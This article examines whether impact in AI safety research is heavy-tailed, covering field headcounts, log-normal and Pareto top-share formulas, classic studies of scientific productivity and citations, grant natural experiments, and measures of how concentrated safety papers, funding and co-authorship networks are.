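# Heavy-tailed variation in impact across AI safety researchers and projects

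## What a heavy-tailed distribution is and why it matters for AI safety

AI safety research aims to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Technical researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), understand how models compute their answers (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations) and protect them against misuse. Others work on policy research, governance and advocacy. People in the field work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, university groups, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office.

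The field is small, but its exact size is unknown. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed every safety organization he could find and estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The largest technical entries are the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people and Anthropic with 40, while the median entry has five. Some readers thought the count was too low, and others thought it was too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the list gave the centre 10 people when the number was closer to 18, and that it missed many Chinese groups as well as academics who do safety work without the label. A reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant questions.

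Counts of company staff differ even more. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 safety staff, about 200 of them at OpenAI, among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's lists have 25 people at OpenAI. Six months of hiring can hardly explain that gap, so the two counts must define safety work differently. Todd estimates in his newsletter that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended). A total between one thousand and a few thousand fits all of these figures.

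### The claim and the decisions that turn on it

Many people in AI safety believe that a small share of the field's researchers, papers, projects or organizations accounts for most of its progress. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, makes a mild version of this claim, saying that talent is often "heavy-tailed" and that top performers are considerably more productive than their peers. Three practical decisions depend on how much more productive they are.

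Whom to hire is one decision that depends on how heavy the tail is. If the best candidate for a post will achieve twenty times as much as the runner-up, an organization should search for a long time, pay for elaborate tests and leave the post empty rather than settle. If the ratio is 1.5, leaving the post empty soon loses more than further searching can gain. 80,000 Hours leans toward the first view, saying that some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants but only a few have what the employer wants, and that the gap between the best and the second-best is often large.

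Funders face a similar choice. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work, described its approach as "hits-based giving". Daniel's *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* notes that the foundation expected a very few of its best projects to account for much or most of its impact. A funder with that expectation tolerates many failures and worries mainly about rejecting the one great project, while a funder who thinks competent projects are roughly equal in value gives more weight to cost and reliability.

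The last decision is a newcomer's choice of whether to join the field. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that train people for the field, estimate that around 2,000 research fellows will go through AI safety programmes in 2026, nearly twice McAleese's count of the whole field a year earlier. Whether a typical fellow should join depends on what a typical person contributes, and the average contribution across the field can be a poor guide to that.

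Managers and grantmakers have to decide whom to hire and what to fund before the work is done, so they can act only on forecasts. The results may turn out very unequal (high ex post dispersion) even when the best forecasts differ much less (low ex ante dispersion).

### Heavy tails and high variance

A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which rare, very large values make up a large share of the total. People often confuse this with high variance, which means only that values lie far from their average. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), a review of evidence from many occupations, point out that neither property implies the other. Both mean that an unusually good opportunity is much better than a typical one. But only heavy tails mean that outliers make up a large share of the total and that someone who extrapolates naively from past cases will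 underestimate how large the next outlier can be.

Two fields can have the same mean and standard deviation but differ in how much their top researchers produce. Suppose half the researchers in one field produce 1 unit of value each and the other half produce 19 each. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 9, which is a lot of variance, but the top 1% of researchers produce only 1.9% of the total, and nobody produces more than 19 units. In a second field with the same mean and standard deviation but a log-normal distribution of value (defined in the next part), the top 1% produce about 6% of the total, and about one researcher in a thousand produces more than 80 units.

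Mathematicians define a heavy tail in several ways, and Daniel's collection lists eight. The choice of definition affects which distributions count. Every log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed if the tail only has to thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, but none is if the variance must be infinite. The most intuitive definition goes back to Bryson in 1974 and is based on how far, on average, people who have passed a high bar exceed it. If the tail is heavy, this average excess grows as the bar rises. With human height it shrinks, and people over two metres are mostly only just over.

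### The log-normal and the Pareto distribution

Analyses of this subject mostly use two families of distributions. One is the log-normal: a quantity is log-normally distributed if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Log-normal distributions tend to arise when many independent factors multiply. The standard deviation of the logarithm, sigma (σ), determines how unequal the distribution is. At σ = 1, someone one standard deviation above the median on the logarithmic scale produces 2.7 times the median. At σ = 2, they produce 7.4 times the median.

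The top share is the fraction of the total that the top fraction p of people hold. For a log-normal it is

top share = Φ(σ − z)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function (the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point) and z is its (1 − p) quantile, the point that only a fraction p of the curve exceeds. For the top 1%, z is 2.33. The reasoning is short. Weight each person by how much they produce, so that the curve describes where the output is and no longer where the people are. For a log-normal, this weighting slides the whole bell curve of logarithms upward by exactly σ standard deviations and leaves its shape alone. The cut-off for the top 1% stood 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the old curve; it stands 2.33 − σ above the centre of the new one. At σ = 1 the top 1% therefore hold Φ(−1.33), about 9% of the total. At σ = 2 they hold Φ(−0.33), about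 37%.

The ratio of the mean to the median has an equally compact form:

mean / median = exp(σ² / 2)

This gives 1.65 at σ = 1 and 7.4 at σ = 2. In the second case 84% of people fall below the average.

That ratio matters for the newcomer's decision because estimates of the value of safety work usually start from the field as a whole. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is an example. Its central scenario has a 50% chance that five years of research cut extinction risk by 5%, which comes to 12.5 billion expected years of life, or 5 million for each of 2,500 researchers. All the inputs are guesses, and are presented as such, but even with exact inputs the last step would mislead a newcomer, because dividing by headcount gives a mean. If contributions were log-normal with this mean, the median researcher would account for about 3 million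 years at σ = 1 and under 700,000 at σ = 2. The value of adding one more person would also depend on what would have happened without them.

The other family is the Pareto distribution, or power law. Here the proportion of people who exceed a level x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and the exponent alpha (α) governs the tail: the smaller α is, the heavier the tail. As long as α is above 1,

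top share = p^(1 − 1/α)

The formula can be derived by setting the proportion equal to p, which gives a cut-off of m × p^(−1/α) for the top fraction p. In a Pareto distribution, the people above any cut-off average α/(α − 1) times that cut-off, and the mean of the whole population is the same multiple of m. The top group's share is its average times its size p, divided by the overall mean, which simplifies to p^(1 − 1/α). At α = 1.16, the top 20% hold about 80% of the total, the familiar "80/20 rule". The same split applies within the top group, so the top 4% of everyone hold 80% of that 80%, or about 64%. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite and top shares are not meaningful.

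| Distribution | Top 1% hold | Top 10% hold | Top 20% hold | Mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 3.4% | 22% | 37% | 1.13 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 9% | 39% | 56% | 1.65 |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 37% | 76% | 88% | 7.4 |
| Log-normal, σ = 3 | 75% | 96% | 98% | 90 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 32% | 45% | 1.4 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 58% | 1.9 |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 53% | 73% | 80% | 4.0 |

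A larger share for the top 1% does not always come with a larger ratio of mean to median. The top 1% hold more of the total in the Pareto case with α = 1.16 than in the log-normal case with σ = 2, yet the median person is closer to the average, because a Pareto distribution has a minimum above zero while log-normal values can be arbitrarily close to zero. The top share is most relevant to a recruiter, and the ratio of mean to median to a typical newcomer.

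It is hard to tell from data which family applies. Clauset and colleagues (2009), as summarized in Daniel's collection, found that citation counts plausibly fit either a power law or a log-normal. The choice may not matter much within the observed range, but it matters a great deal further out. A log-normal with σ = 1.68 and the Pareto both give the top 20% about 80% of the total, but the top 1% hold 26% under the log-normal and 53% under the Pareto, and the top 0.1% hold 8% and 39% respectively. In a field of 1,100 people the top 0.1% is one person, so confirming an 80/20 split reveals little about the single best researcher's share of the total. Daniel and Todd therefore advise against relying on the specific curves in published papers beyond the range of the data.

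### How heavy, and among whom

Every log-normal counts as heavy-tailed under the usual definition, whatever its σ, so calling a distribution heavy-tailed tells the reader almost nothing about how large a share the top holds. Daniel and Todd collected examples that show this, though none are from AI safety. One large meta-analysis fitted normal curves, which have thin tails, to the output of workers such as cooks and mail carriers, and on those curves the top 1% produce 3% to 3.7% of the total. Among the heavy-tailed examples, the top 1%'s share ranges from about 4%, for the number of papers that scientists with long careers write, to more than 80%, for the market value of companies that the start-up investor Y Combinator funded. The cooks' figure is thus much closer to the scientists' than the scientists' is to the start-ups', even though only the cooks' curve is thin-tailed. A log-normal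 with σ = 0.5 even gives its top 1% a smaller share than the cooks' normal curve does.

A hirer or funder can use the share of total impact that comes from the top 1% or 10%, or the ratio of a top performer's impact to the median performer's.

That number depends on who is counted. Many people who publish a scientific paper publish very few, often because they leave academia after a doctorate. Including them makes the top 1% a larger group, which raises its share of the total, and much of the inequality disappears when only long careers are counted. For example, if 1,000 active researchers have log-normal output with σ = 1, the top 1%, ten people, hold 9% of it. If the count also includes 9,000 people who once took a course and produced nothing, the top 1% becomes a hundred people, who hold 39%, even though nobody's output has changed.

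A narrower population can also look more unequal. The top 20% of American billionaires, a few hundred people, hold about 88% of all billionaire wealth but at most 30% of the wealth of all Americans. Daniel and Todd suspect that heavily selected groups tend to have heavier tails because their members have had more opportunity to build on earlier success, but they do not know how general the pattern is.

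AI safety has no settled population over which to measure impact, as the headcounts above suggest. "The top 1% of AI safety researchers" could mean 1% of the people at labelled safety organizations, of everyone who has written a safety paper, or of everyone who has completed a fellowship. A hiring manager needs to know how much impact varies among plausible applicants, which may differ from how much it varies in any of these groups.

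### Output, influence and reduction in risk

Describing a distribution requires specifying the quantity as well as the population. Output is what a person or project produces, such as papers, software, evaluations or policy drafts. Measured influence is how much other people take up that output, as recorded in citations, downloads or prizes. Reduction in risk is how much less likely or less severe the work makes a catastrophe from AI.

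Output, influence and reduction in risk can each have a different top share, so a figure for one does not carry over to the others. Nearly all the measurements are of output and influence, because these leave records. The field exists to reduce risk, but nobody can directly observe how much a person or project reduces it.

Unlike the other two, it can also be negative, because safety work can make matters worse. 80,000 Hours reports that some people think the field's effect so far has been mostly negative, for instance because it sped up AI progress by drawing attention to the technology's economic potential. The top projects' share of total impact is easy to interpret only when all values are positive. If harmful projects cancel part of the good done by others, the total shrinks and the best projects' share of it rises, however thin the tail is. If harm and good balance exactly, the total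 is zero and the share is undefined. Someone who says that a handful of projects account for most of the reduction in AI risk may therefore mean that those projects were extraordinary, or that much of the remaining work achieved nothing or did harm.

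## How unequal scientific output is, and what produces the inequality

Researchers have counted scientists' papers for a century, and the counts were very unequal from the start. In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted chemists' papers in the index *Chemical Abstracts* and physicists' contributions in a reference work on the history of physics. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) reports that he found about 60% of contributors appeared only once, and that the number who appeared n times was about 1/n² of the number who appeared once. For every 100 people with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. The 60% follows from the square, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is about 1.64, and 1/1.64 is 61%. *Lotka's law* (Black, 2004) gives a general form in which the exponent can vary but is often close to 2.

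Under Lotka's law, the share of papers written by the most prolific authors depends on the maximum number one person can write. The number of people with at least n papers falls roughly as 1/n, like a Pareto distribution with α = 1, so the total number of papers also depends on that maximum. If the maximum is 100, people with more than ten papers make up 5% of authors and write 44% of all papers. If it is 1,000, they make up 6% and write 61%.

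Lotka's lists leave out scientists who publish nothing. William Shockley, a physicist who helped invent the transistor, included them by studying the whole professional staff of large laboratories. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) reproduces a typical case, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers. Daniel and Todd list seven studies that found citations per paper to be heavy-tailed too, the earliest by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price in 1965.

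### How science compares with other work

Daniel and Todd list such findings alongside figures from other occupations. The last column of this selection from their tables compares the person at the 99th percentile with the median.

| What they count | Top 10% hold | Top 1% hold | Top 0.1% hold | 99th percentile / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder equity, Y Combinator companies | – | over 80% | – | – |
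| Citations to papers in *Nature*, authors with roughly above-average counts | 51% | 26% | 13% | 16 |
| Papers in *Nature*, authors with at least one full paper's credit | 38% | 14% | 5.3% | 9.5 |
| Career citations, scientists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% | 1.3% | 7.5 |
| Career papers, scientists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% | 0.6% | 3.8 |
| Output of cooks and similar workers | 31% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 1.7 |
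| Output of mail carriers and similar workers | 27% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 1.4 |

None of these rows is about AI safety, or even about AI research.

The top 1% shares for cooks and mail carriers are about twice what they should be. To produce 3.7% of output, the top 1% of cooks would have to average 3.7 times the mean, but a cook at the 99th percentile produces 1.7 times the median, and the best cook in 10,000 produces 2.2 times. Daniel and Todd warn that they did not fully check their spreadsheets. They give a standard deviation for cooks of 32% of the mean, so if output is normally distributed, the top 1% produce about 1.8% of it. The same calculation gives 1.5% for mail carriers. Scientists' papers are therefore about twice as concentrated as cooks' output, and their citations about four times as concentrated.

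In the two citation rows, the top 1% receive 26% of the *Nature* citations but only 7% of career citations. This difference is weak evidence that more selected groups have heavier tails, because the rows cover different kinds of publication record. The career row includes only people who published steadily for at least 20 years, while the *Nature* row includes careers of any length. *Nature* is also a single journal in which most authors appear rarely. When credit is divided among co-authors, only about 8% of them have one full paper's worth. One lucky paper can therefore account for most of an author's *Nature* citations, whereas good and bad luck largely cancel over a long career.

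The two rows also use different curves. The *Nature* shares come from a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.4, and the career shares come from a simulation with log-normal factors. The shares of the top 20% are fairly close, at 62% and 51%, but the shares of the top 0.1%, where the choice of curve matters most, differ by a factor of ten. The *Nature* row is therefore weak evidence that ability is more unequal at the top.

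### Many abilities multiplied together

Shockley suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper requires several abilities whose effects multiply. Daniel and Todd reproduce his list of eight, which includes thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognizing a worthwhile result, writing adequately, learning from criticism and persisting through revisions. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would be about 26 times (1.5⁸) as productive. If the effects added instead of multiplying, the same person would be only 50% more productive.

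Small differences in ability are enough to produce the inequality in the table. The career papers row is based on a log-normal curve with σ of about 0.57. Eight independent abilities would produce that spread if a person one standard deviation above the median were about 22% better at each.

Shockley also suggested that people differ slightly in how many ideas they can consider at once. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas, from 32 subsets for five ideas to 128 for seven. He labeled both suggestions as speculation.

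80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* describes a related mechanism, in which a task fails if any one of its steps fails. A person with a 95% success rate on each step completes a ten-step task 60% of the time, while a person with a 90% rate completes it 35% of the time.

If multiplication is the main cause, output should be roughly log-normal, and differences between people should persist from one project to the next. An employer who can measure several of the abilities could then predict a good part of the difference. Whether abilities do multiply is an open question. Daniel and Todd cite a reanalysis of four data sets and a later meta-analysis of job performance in which adding traits fitted better than multiplying them, but this work mostly covers ordinary jobs, and Daniel and Todd did not examine it closely.

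### Success that leads to more success

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that recognition goes disproportionately to scientists who already have it. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more. If one of two equally able young scientists wins a prize, the winner gains status and resources that lead to a better career. The general term for this process is cumulative advantage.

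Chance alone can produce large inequalities, as a simple urn model shows. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After many draws the proportion of red balls settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. The early draws decide the outcome, even though the colours start out equal. Price based his 1976 theory of citations on a modified version of this urn, in which a paper gains new citations in proportion to those it already has.

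Citations might behave like this because many scientists appear to copy references from other papers' lists, and a paper already on many lists is more likely to be copied. In the model of *Copied citations create renowned papers?*, each scientist picks three papers at random, cites them and copies a quarter of their references. The model reproduces the observed distribution of citations even though no paper in it is better than any other. Simkin (2021) explains in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* that the model's most-cited papers were simply the oldest, and that papers of the same age differed too little in citations. Letting scientists pick only recent papers fixed this.

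So a heavy tail in citations does not by itself show that some papers are much better than others. Cumulative advantage predicts that the citation counts of equally good papers will diverge over time, and that a chance early success will affect how many citations a paper gets later.

### Small differences at a large scale

The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 how small differences in skill can lead to large differences in income. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) names two conditions for this: one person's work must be able to reach a large market, and buyers must be unable to make up for lower quality by buying more. Singers meet both conditions, because a recording can reach any number of listeners, and listeners who want the best singer will not accept two slightly worse ones. Plumbers do not meet the first, because they can serve only one household at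 a time.

Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, so one improvement to a model reaches all of them. Computing power limits how many large experiments a company can run, so hiring more people does not replace good judgement about which ones to run. Suppose a company can run ten experiments, and a very good researcher would learn something from two of them while the best would learn something from three. If all the very good researchers learn the same two things, hiring more of them won't teach the company the third.

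Epoch AI's rough figures for annual pay are about $50,000 for a postdoc, around $1 million for a typical researcher at a leading AI company, and over $30 million for a few stars. According to Rosen's account, a researcher who is only twice as good could earn many times as much. But Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality, and other factors also raise top pay. Stars know their employers' trade secrets, many manage teams, and companies that believe they are in a race will pay a lot for a small edge.

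*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census earnings records for 42,000 AI researchers. Between 2001 and 2021, top 1% earnings rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, after adjusting for inflation. The best industry researchers are very unlikely to have become three times as able in twenty years, so most of the rise probably reflects an increase in what their work was worth to employers. The study also found that researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year and patented far more, so paper counts miss much of what some of the best-paid AI researchers do.

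A difference in value that comes from scale is still real to an employer. A safety technique that every major developer adopts affects all their models, so a slightly better version could be worth a great deal. But pay ratios are poor evidence that one researcher is a hundred times as skilled as another.

### The Q model

The most detailed attempt to separate a scientist's own contribution from luck is the Q model, which Sinatra, Wang and colleagues presented in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They started with 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals and kept the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no gap of more than five years. They measured each paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication, and they checked their main conclusions in six other disciplines.

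Sinatra and colleagues first looked at when scientists publish their most-cited paper. It was equally likely to be any paper in the sequence, from first to last. Most scientists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they write most of their papers then. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the order of each scientist's papers, the pattern over time did not change.

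They then tested whether scientists differ in anything besides how many papers they write. In their equal-ability model, all papers draw their citations from the same distribution, so prolific scientists' most-cited papers have more citations only because these scientists draw more often. The model did not reproduce how the citations of a scientist's most-cited paper rise with the number of papers, or explain why scientists whose other papers are well cited also have more citations for their most-cited paper. Simkin points out that they calculated the equal-ability curve for the second comparison incorrectly. On his own simulated data, the correct calculation makes the model's failure much smaller, but he agrees that pure chance cannot explain why some scientists have so many highly cited papers.

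The Q model therefore gives each scientist a constant factor:

citations to a paper = Q × p

Here Q belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout the career, while p is luck, which each paper draws afresh from a distribution common to all scientists. The number of papers, N, also differs between scientists. All three are log-normal, with these estimates:

| Factor | Variance of the logarithm | σ | 99th percentile / median |
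|---|---|---|---|
| Luck of a paper (p) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 9.4 |
| The scientist's factor (Q) | 0.21 | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| Number of papers (N) | 0.33 | 0.57 | 3.8 |

Luck is independent of Q and N. Those two have a covariance of 0.09 (a correlation of about 0.34), so scientists whose papers do well also tend to write somewhat more papers.

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and if the factors are independent, so do the variances of those logarithms. For a single paper, luck contributes 0.93 and Q contributes 0.21, so luck accounts for 82% of the total variance of 1.14. Luck matters much less over a career. The median scientist in the sample writes about 28 papers, and averaging over 28 draws cuts the variance due to luck from 0.93 to about 0.05. The variance of the logarithm of total career citations is then roughly 0.33 from the number of papers, 0.21 from Q, 0.18 from the tendency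 of scientists with higher Q to write more papers, and 0.05 from luck.

Luck is therefore the main influence on a single paper's citations, but differences between scientists matter more over a career, if those differences include how many papers they write. The number of papers varies more than Q does, so the estimates do not support Daniel and Todd's claim that Q is the primary cause of the large differences in career citations. Q is the main influence only on average citations per paper.

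The same arithmetic helps to explain the *Nature* figures. If these physicists had one paper each, the top 1% would receive about 10% of the citations. Ranking them by their average citations over 28 papers would give the top 1% only about 3.5% of the sum of those averages. The same physicists look more unequal on the shorter record because it leaves more room for luck.

A high Q makes additional papers more valuable. In the model, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 has to write about 100 papers to get one with 30 citations, while a scientist with a Q of 10 who writes as many can expect their best paper to get 250. Doubling the number of papers adds about seven citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

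Q appears to be fairly stable. For 95% of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their careers was no larger than chance would produce. This doesn't show how well an early estimate of Q forecasts the rest of a career, and *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) presents evidence that a constant Q misses real changes within careers.

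Two limits matter when applying the model to a young field. The sample excludes people who left physics after a few papers. Also, Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as an ability, but they acknowledge that it could also reflect a scientist's education, institution or subfield, and that the mathematics would be the same.

### A natural experiment on research grants

If success leads to more success, then giving an award to only one of two equally good scientists should make their careers diverge. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies a setting close to this experiment. The main Dutch research funder ranks recent PhDs by review score and gives everyone above a cut-off an early-career grant of €250,000. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have almost the same scores, so which of them get the grant is close to random.

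Applicants just above the funding cutoff later raised much more money than those just below it. Of the narrow winners, 26% went on to win a mid-career grant, against 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in funding, not counting the first grant, which is 40% of the gap between the best-ranked and worst-ranked applicants. They were also more likely to be full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%).

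Part of the reason was that only 40% of losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of winners. Among those who applied, about 25% of losers and 44% of winners succeeded. The difference in application rates explains between a third and a half of the winners' advantage, depending on the order of the calculation.

But the grant had no visible effect on research output. Publications, citations and the h-index (a measure that combines the two) rose smoothly with applicants' rank, with no jump at the cut-off before or after the competition. Cumulative advantage clearly affected who got money and jobs, but it had no measurable effect on who produced more or better-cited work, at least among applicants near the cut-off.

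Other funders show a weaker version of the same pattern. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on fourteen programmes run by six funders. Across all applicants, 26% of those who had won early funding won funding later, compared with 15% of those who had not. Near the cut-off the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a model of the full data, earlier success made people more likely to apply again but did not reliably improve their review scores. A reviewer noted that the study followed people only when they reapplied to the same funder, so it may miss success elsewhere.

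*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of UK applicants, also reports that early grants increased later research income but made no other overall difference to academic output. Among women, however, those who won grants improved their citations more than those who did not.

These studies test the advantages of having money and of having won a grant, but not whether a famous name attracts citations. Cumulative advantage could therefore still explain part of the inequality in citations.

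### Whether a 25-fold gap in citations is a 25-fold gap in quality

In Daniel and Todd's simulation, the scientist who ranks first in 10,000 has about 25 times as many career citations as the median scientist. A common objection is that if everyone cites the best-known paper on a subject, the runner-up may be nearly as good but get almost no citations. Citations could therefore be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not, according to 80,000 Hours.

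The size of the effect depends on how strongly attention amplifies quality. If citations rise with the square of quality, a 25-fold gap in citations corresponds to a fivefold gap in quality, and a top 1% that receives 7% of the citations accounts for only about 3% of the quality. If they rise with the cube, the same citation gap corresponds to a gap in quality of just under threefold. Nobody has measured the exponent, and it could be below 1 for work so basic that people use it without citing it.

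Simkin takes the objection furthest. In his simulation, 1,000 equally talented scientists publish 25 papers each, and others are more likely to copy a citation if the cited author already has many citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. The probability of that happening by pure chance is about 0.2%. The results also resemble several of the patterns from which Sinatra and colleagues inferred Q. In an earlier paper, *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, Simkin (2020) concluded that if a high Q reflects any ability, it is more likely to be skill at marketing.

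Some citations are certainly copied. Simkin describes an invented reference from a publisher's formatting template that collected 400 citations. He also found only six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. But fewer than 1% of all mathematicians are on that list, so prize winners are almost 30 times as likely to be there. Citations thus reflect, though imperfectly, something that expert judges also value.

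His simulation also leaves out the order of papers, because they all appear at once. If reputation built up during a career and drove citations, later papers should do better than earlier ones. Sinatra and colleagues found no such trend after allowing for the number of papers. This test would not detect an advantage that a scientist has from the start, such as a doctorate from a famous laboratory, because it would look just like a constant Q.

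Measuring ability before anyone has a reputation gives better evidence. Agarwal and Gaulé, whose 2018 study Daniel and Todd summarize, found that each additional point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was associated with 4.5% more citations in a later mathematical career. At that rate, ten more points correspond to about 55% more citations, and the full 42 points to about six times as many. One school test misses much of what makes a good researcher, so the true effect of ability may be larger. Citations therefore reflect real differences between people, but a funder who pays 25 times as much for a scientist with 25 times the citations is probably overestimating the difference in the quality of their work.

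## How concentrated AI safety research is among papers, authors and organizations

The top shares given so far are for science in general. In AI safety, researchers have counted papers, mapped co-authorship, and added up grants and citations, but nobody appears to have published the share of papers or citations held by the top 1% or 10% of safety authors. How concentrated the field looks depends heavily on what is counted. Many organizations write the papers, but a few funders give most of the grants, and a small share of the papers gets most of the citations.

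### Papers and the organizations behind them

In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. The annual number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS. Nearly three quarters of these safety papers fall into four of the 17 research areas: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), resistance to inputs designed to fool a model (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286).

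The researchers then searched the full texts for names from a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders, and assigned each matching paper to the organization that seemed to have led it. No organization led more than about 2% of the papers. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led the most, with 48, followed by Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, these three companies have authors on at most 10% of safety papers.

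The order of the top organizations means little because the rules favoured some organizations. A fellowship could count as a paper's main organization even if the authors mentioned it only in the acknowledgments, whereas a company had to lead the paper. The classifier also used a looser standard for Mila than for the companies.

A bigger problem is that safety groups publish much of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts and never submit it to these conferences. The conferences accepted only nine papers on AI control (ways of using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm) and five on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them). One researcher put the number of papers with contributions from MATS at about 185, nearly four times the 48 in the conference count. Specialist organizations probably produce a disproportionate share of the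 missing work, so output is likely to be more concentrated than in the conference count.

### Why funding looks more concentrated than output

Judging by the acknowledgments in the same papers, funding looks much more concentrated than output. Authors acknowledge Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8, so one foundation gets most of the credit given to philanthropic funders of safety. But those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. Most authors name no safety funder, presumably because universities, companies and general science budgets pay for their work. Funding looks more concentrated because it is counted only for the minority whom specialist philanthropists support, while output is counted for everyone who writes safety papers.

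Papers tied to a safety organization or funder have become a smaller share of the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to one on the researchers' list, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, but the share for 2019 to 2025 as a whole was about a third, so the decline is real unless the list misses many newer organizations. The specialist groups publish more every year, but other researchers have increased their output faster.

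Acknowledgments also overstate Open Philanthropy's lead in funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) lists individual grants worth $763.6 million up to mid-2026. Open Philanthropy gave $177 million (23%), the UK AI Security Institute about $159 million (21%) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, $144 million (19%). Together, these three of about 20 funders gave 63% of the money. Open Philanthropy's own annual totals add up to $304.5 million, which would raise its share to 34%. It dominated the field's funding until about 2022, after which several governments began to spend large sums.

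Grants vary greatly in size. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, and $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI.

Money and papers also go to different topics. Interpretability makes up 28% of the safety papers at the conferences but received about $1 million in itemized grants, or 0.1% of the total. The largest sum, $326 million, went to building the field through funds, fellowships and government programmes. Companies and universities probably pay for most interpretability research from their own budgets, which lists of grants don't include, so a funder's share of grants doesn't reliably show its share of the research.

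### Who holds the co-authorship network together

Even if many people write papers, the field could depend on a few who connect the rest. To look for them, two social scientists hand-picked 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and linked people who had written one together. The network has 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

They ranked the authors by betweenness centrality. Any two authors can usually be linked through a chain of co-authors, and a person's betweenness centrality is the proportion of the shortest such chains, across all pairs of other people, that pass through that person. If a pair has two equally short chains, each counts as half. Someone who is the only link between two groups of ten people is on all 100 chains between the groups, while someone who has written only with one close-knit team is on none.

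More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. People with more than one affiliation, most of whom moved between sectors in mid-career, are less than 10% of authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. These percentages cannot both apply to all 1,815 authors, because 60% of the top quarter would be about 270 people, while 10% of all authors is only about 180. The percentile may cover only authors with betweenness above zero.

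Part of the pattern also comes from how betweenness is measured. An author with only one paper in the set always has a betweenness of zero, because their co-authors are already directly linked to each other. An author also generally needs at least two papers to show different affiliations. People with several affiliations would therefore rank high even if moving between institutions did nothing to connect the field. Comparing them with single-affiliation authors who have written the same number of papers would show how much the moves matter.

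Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers of any institutions, but elite universities ranked higher on a measure of links to other well-connected institutions. This suggests that company researchers write mostly with their own colleagues.

The choice of papers is a more serious weakness. The two social scientists started from landmark papers, searched the publications of prominent researchers and checked the result against four reading lists by experts. Prominent people therefore probably had more papers in the network than others did, so some of the concentration the social scientists found came from their method. Commenters objected that 200 papers was a narrow base and that the result reflected one community's canon. One estimated that adding the papers listed by several fellowship programmes and non-profits would bring the set to 400 or 500. The social scientists agreed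 that a larger, less selective set would be an important check.

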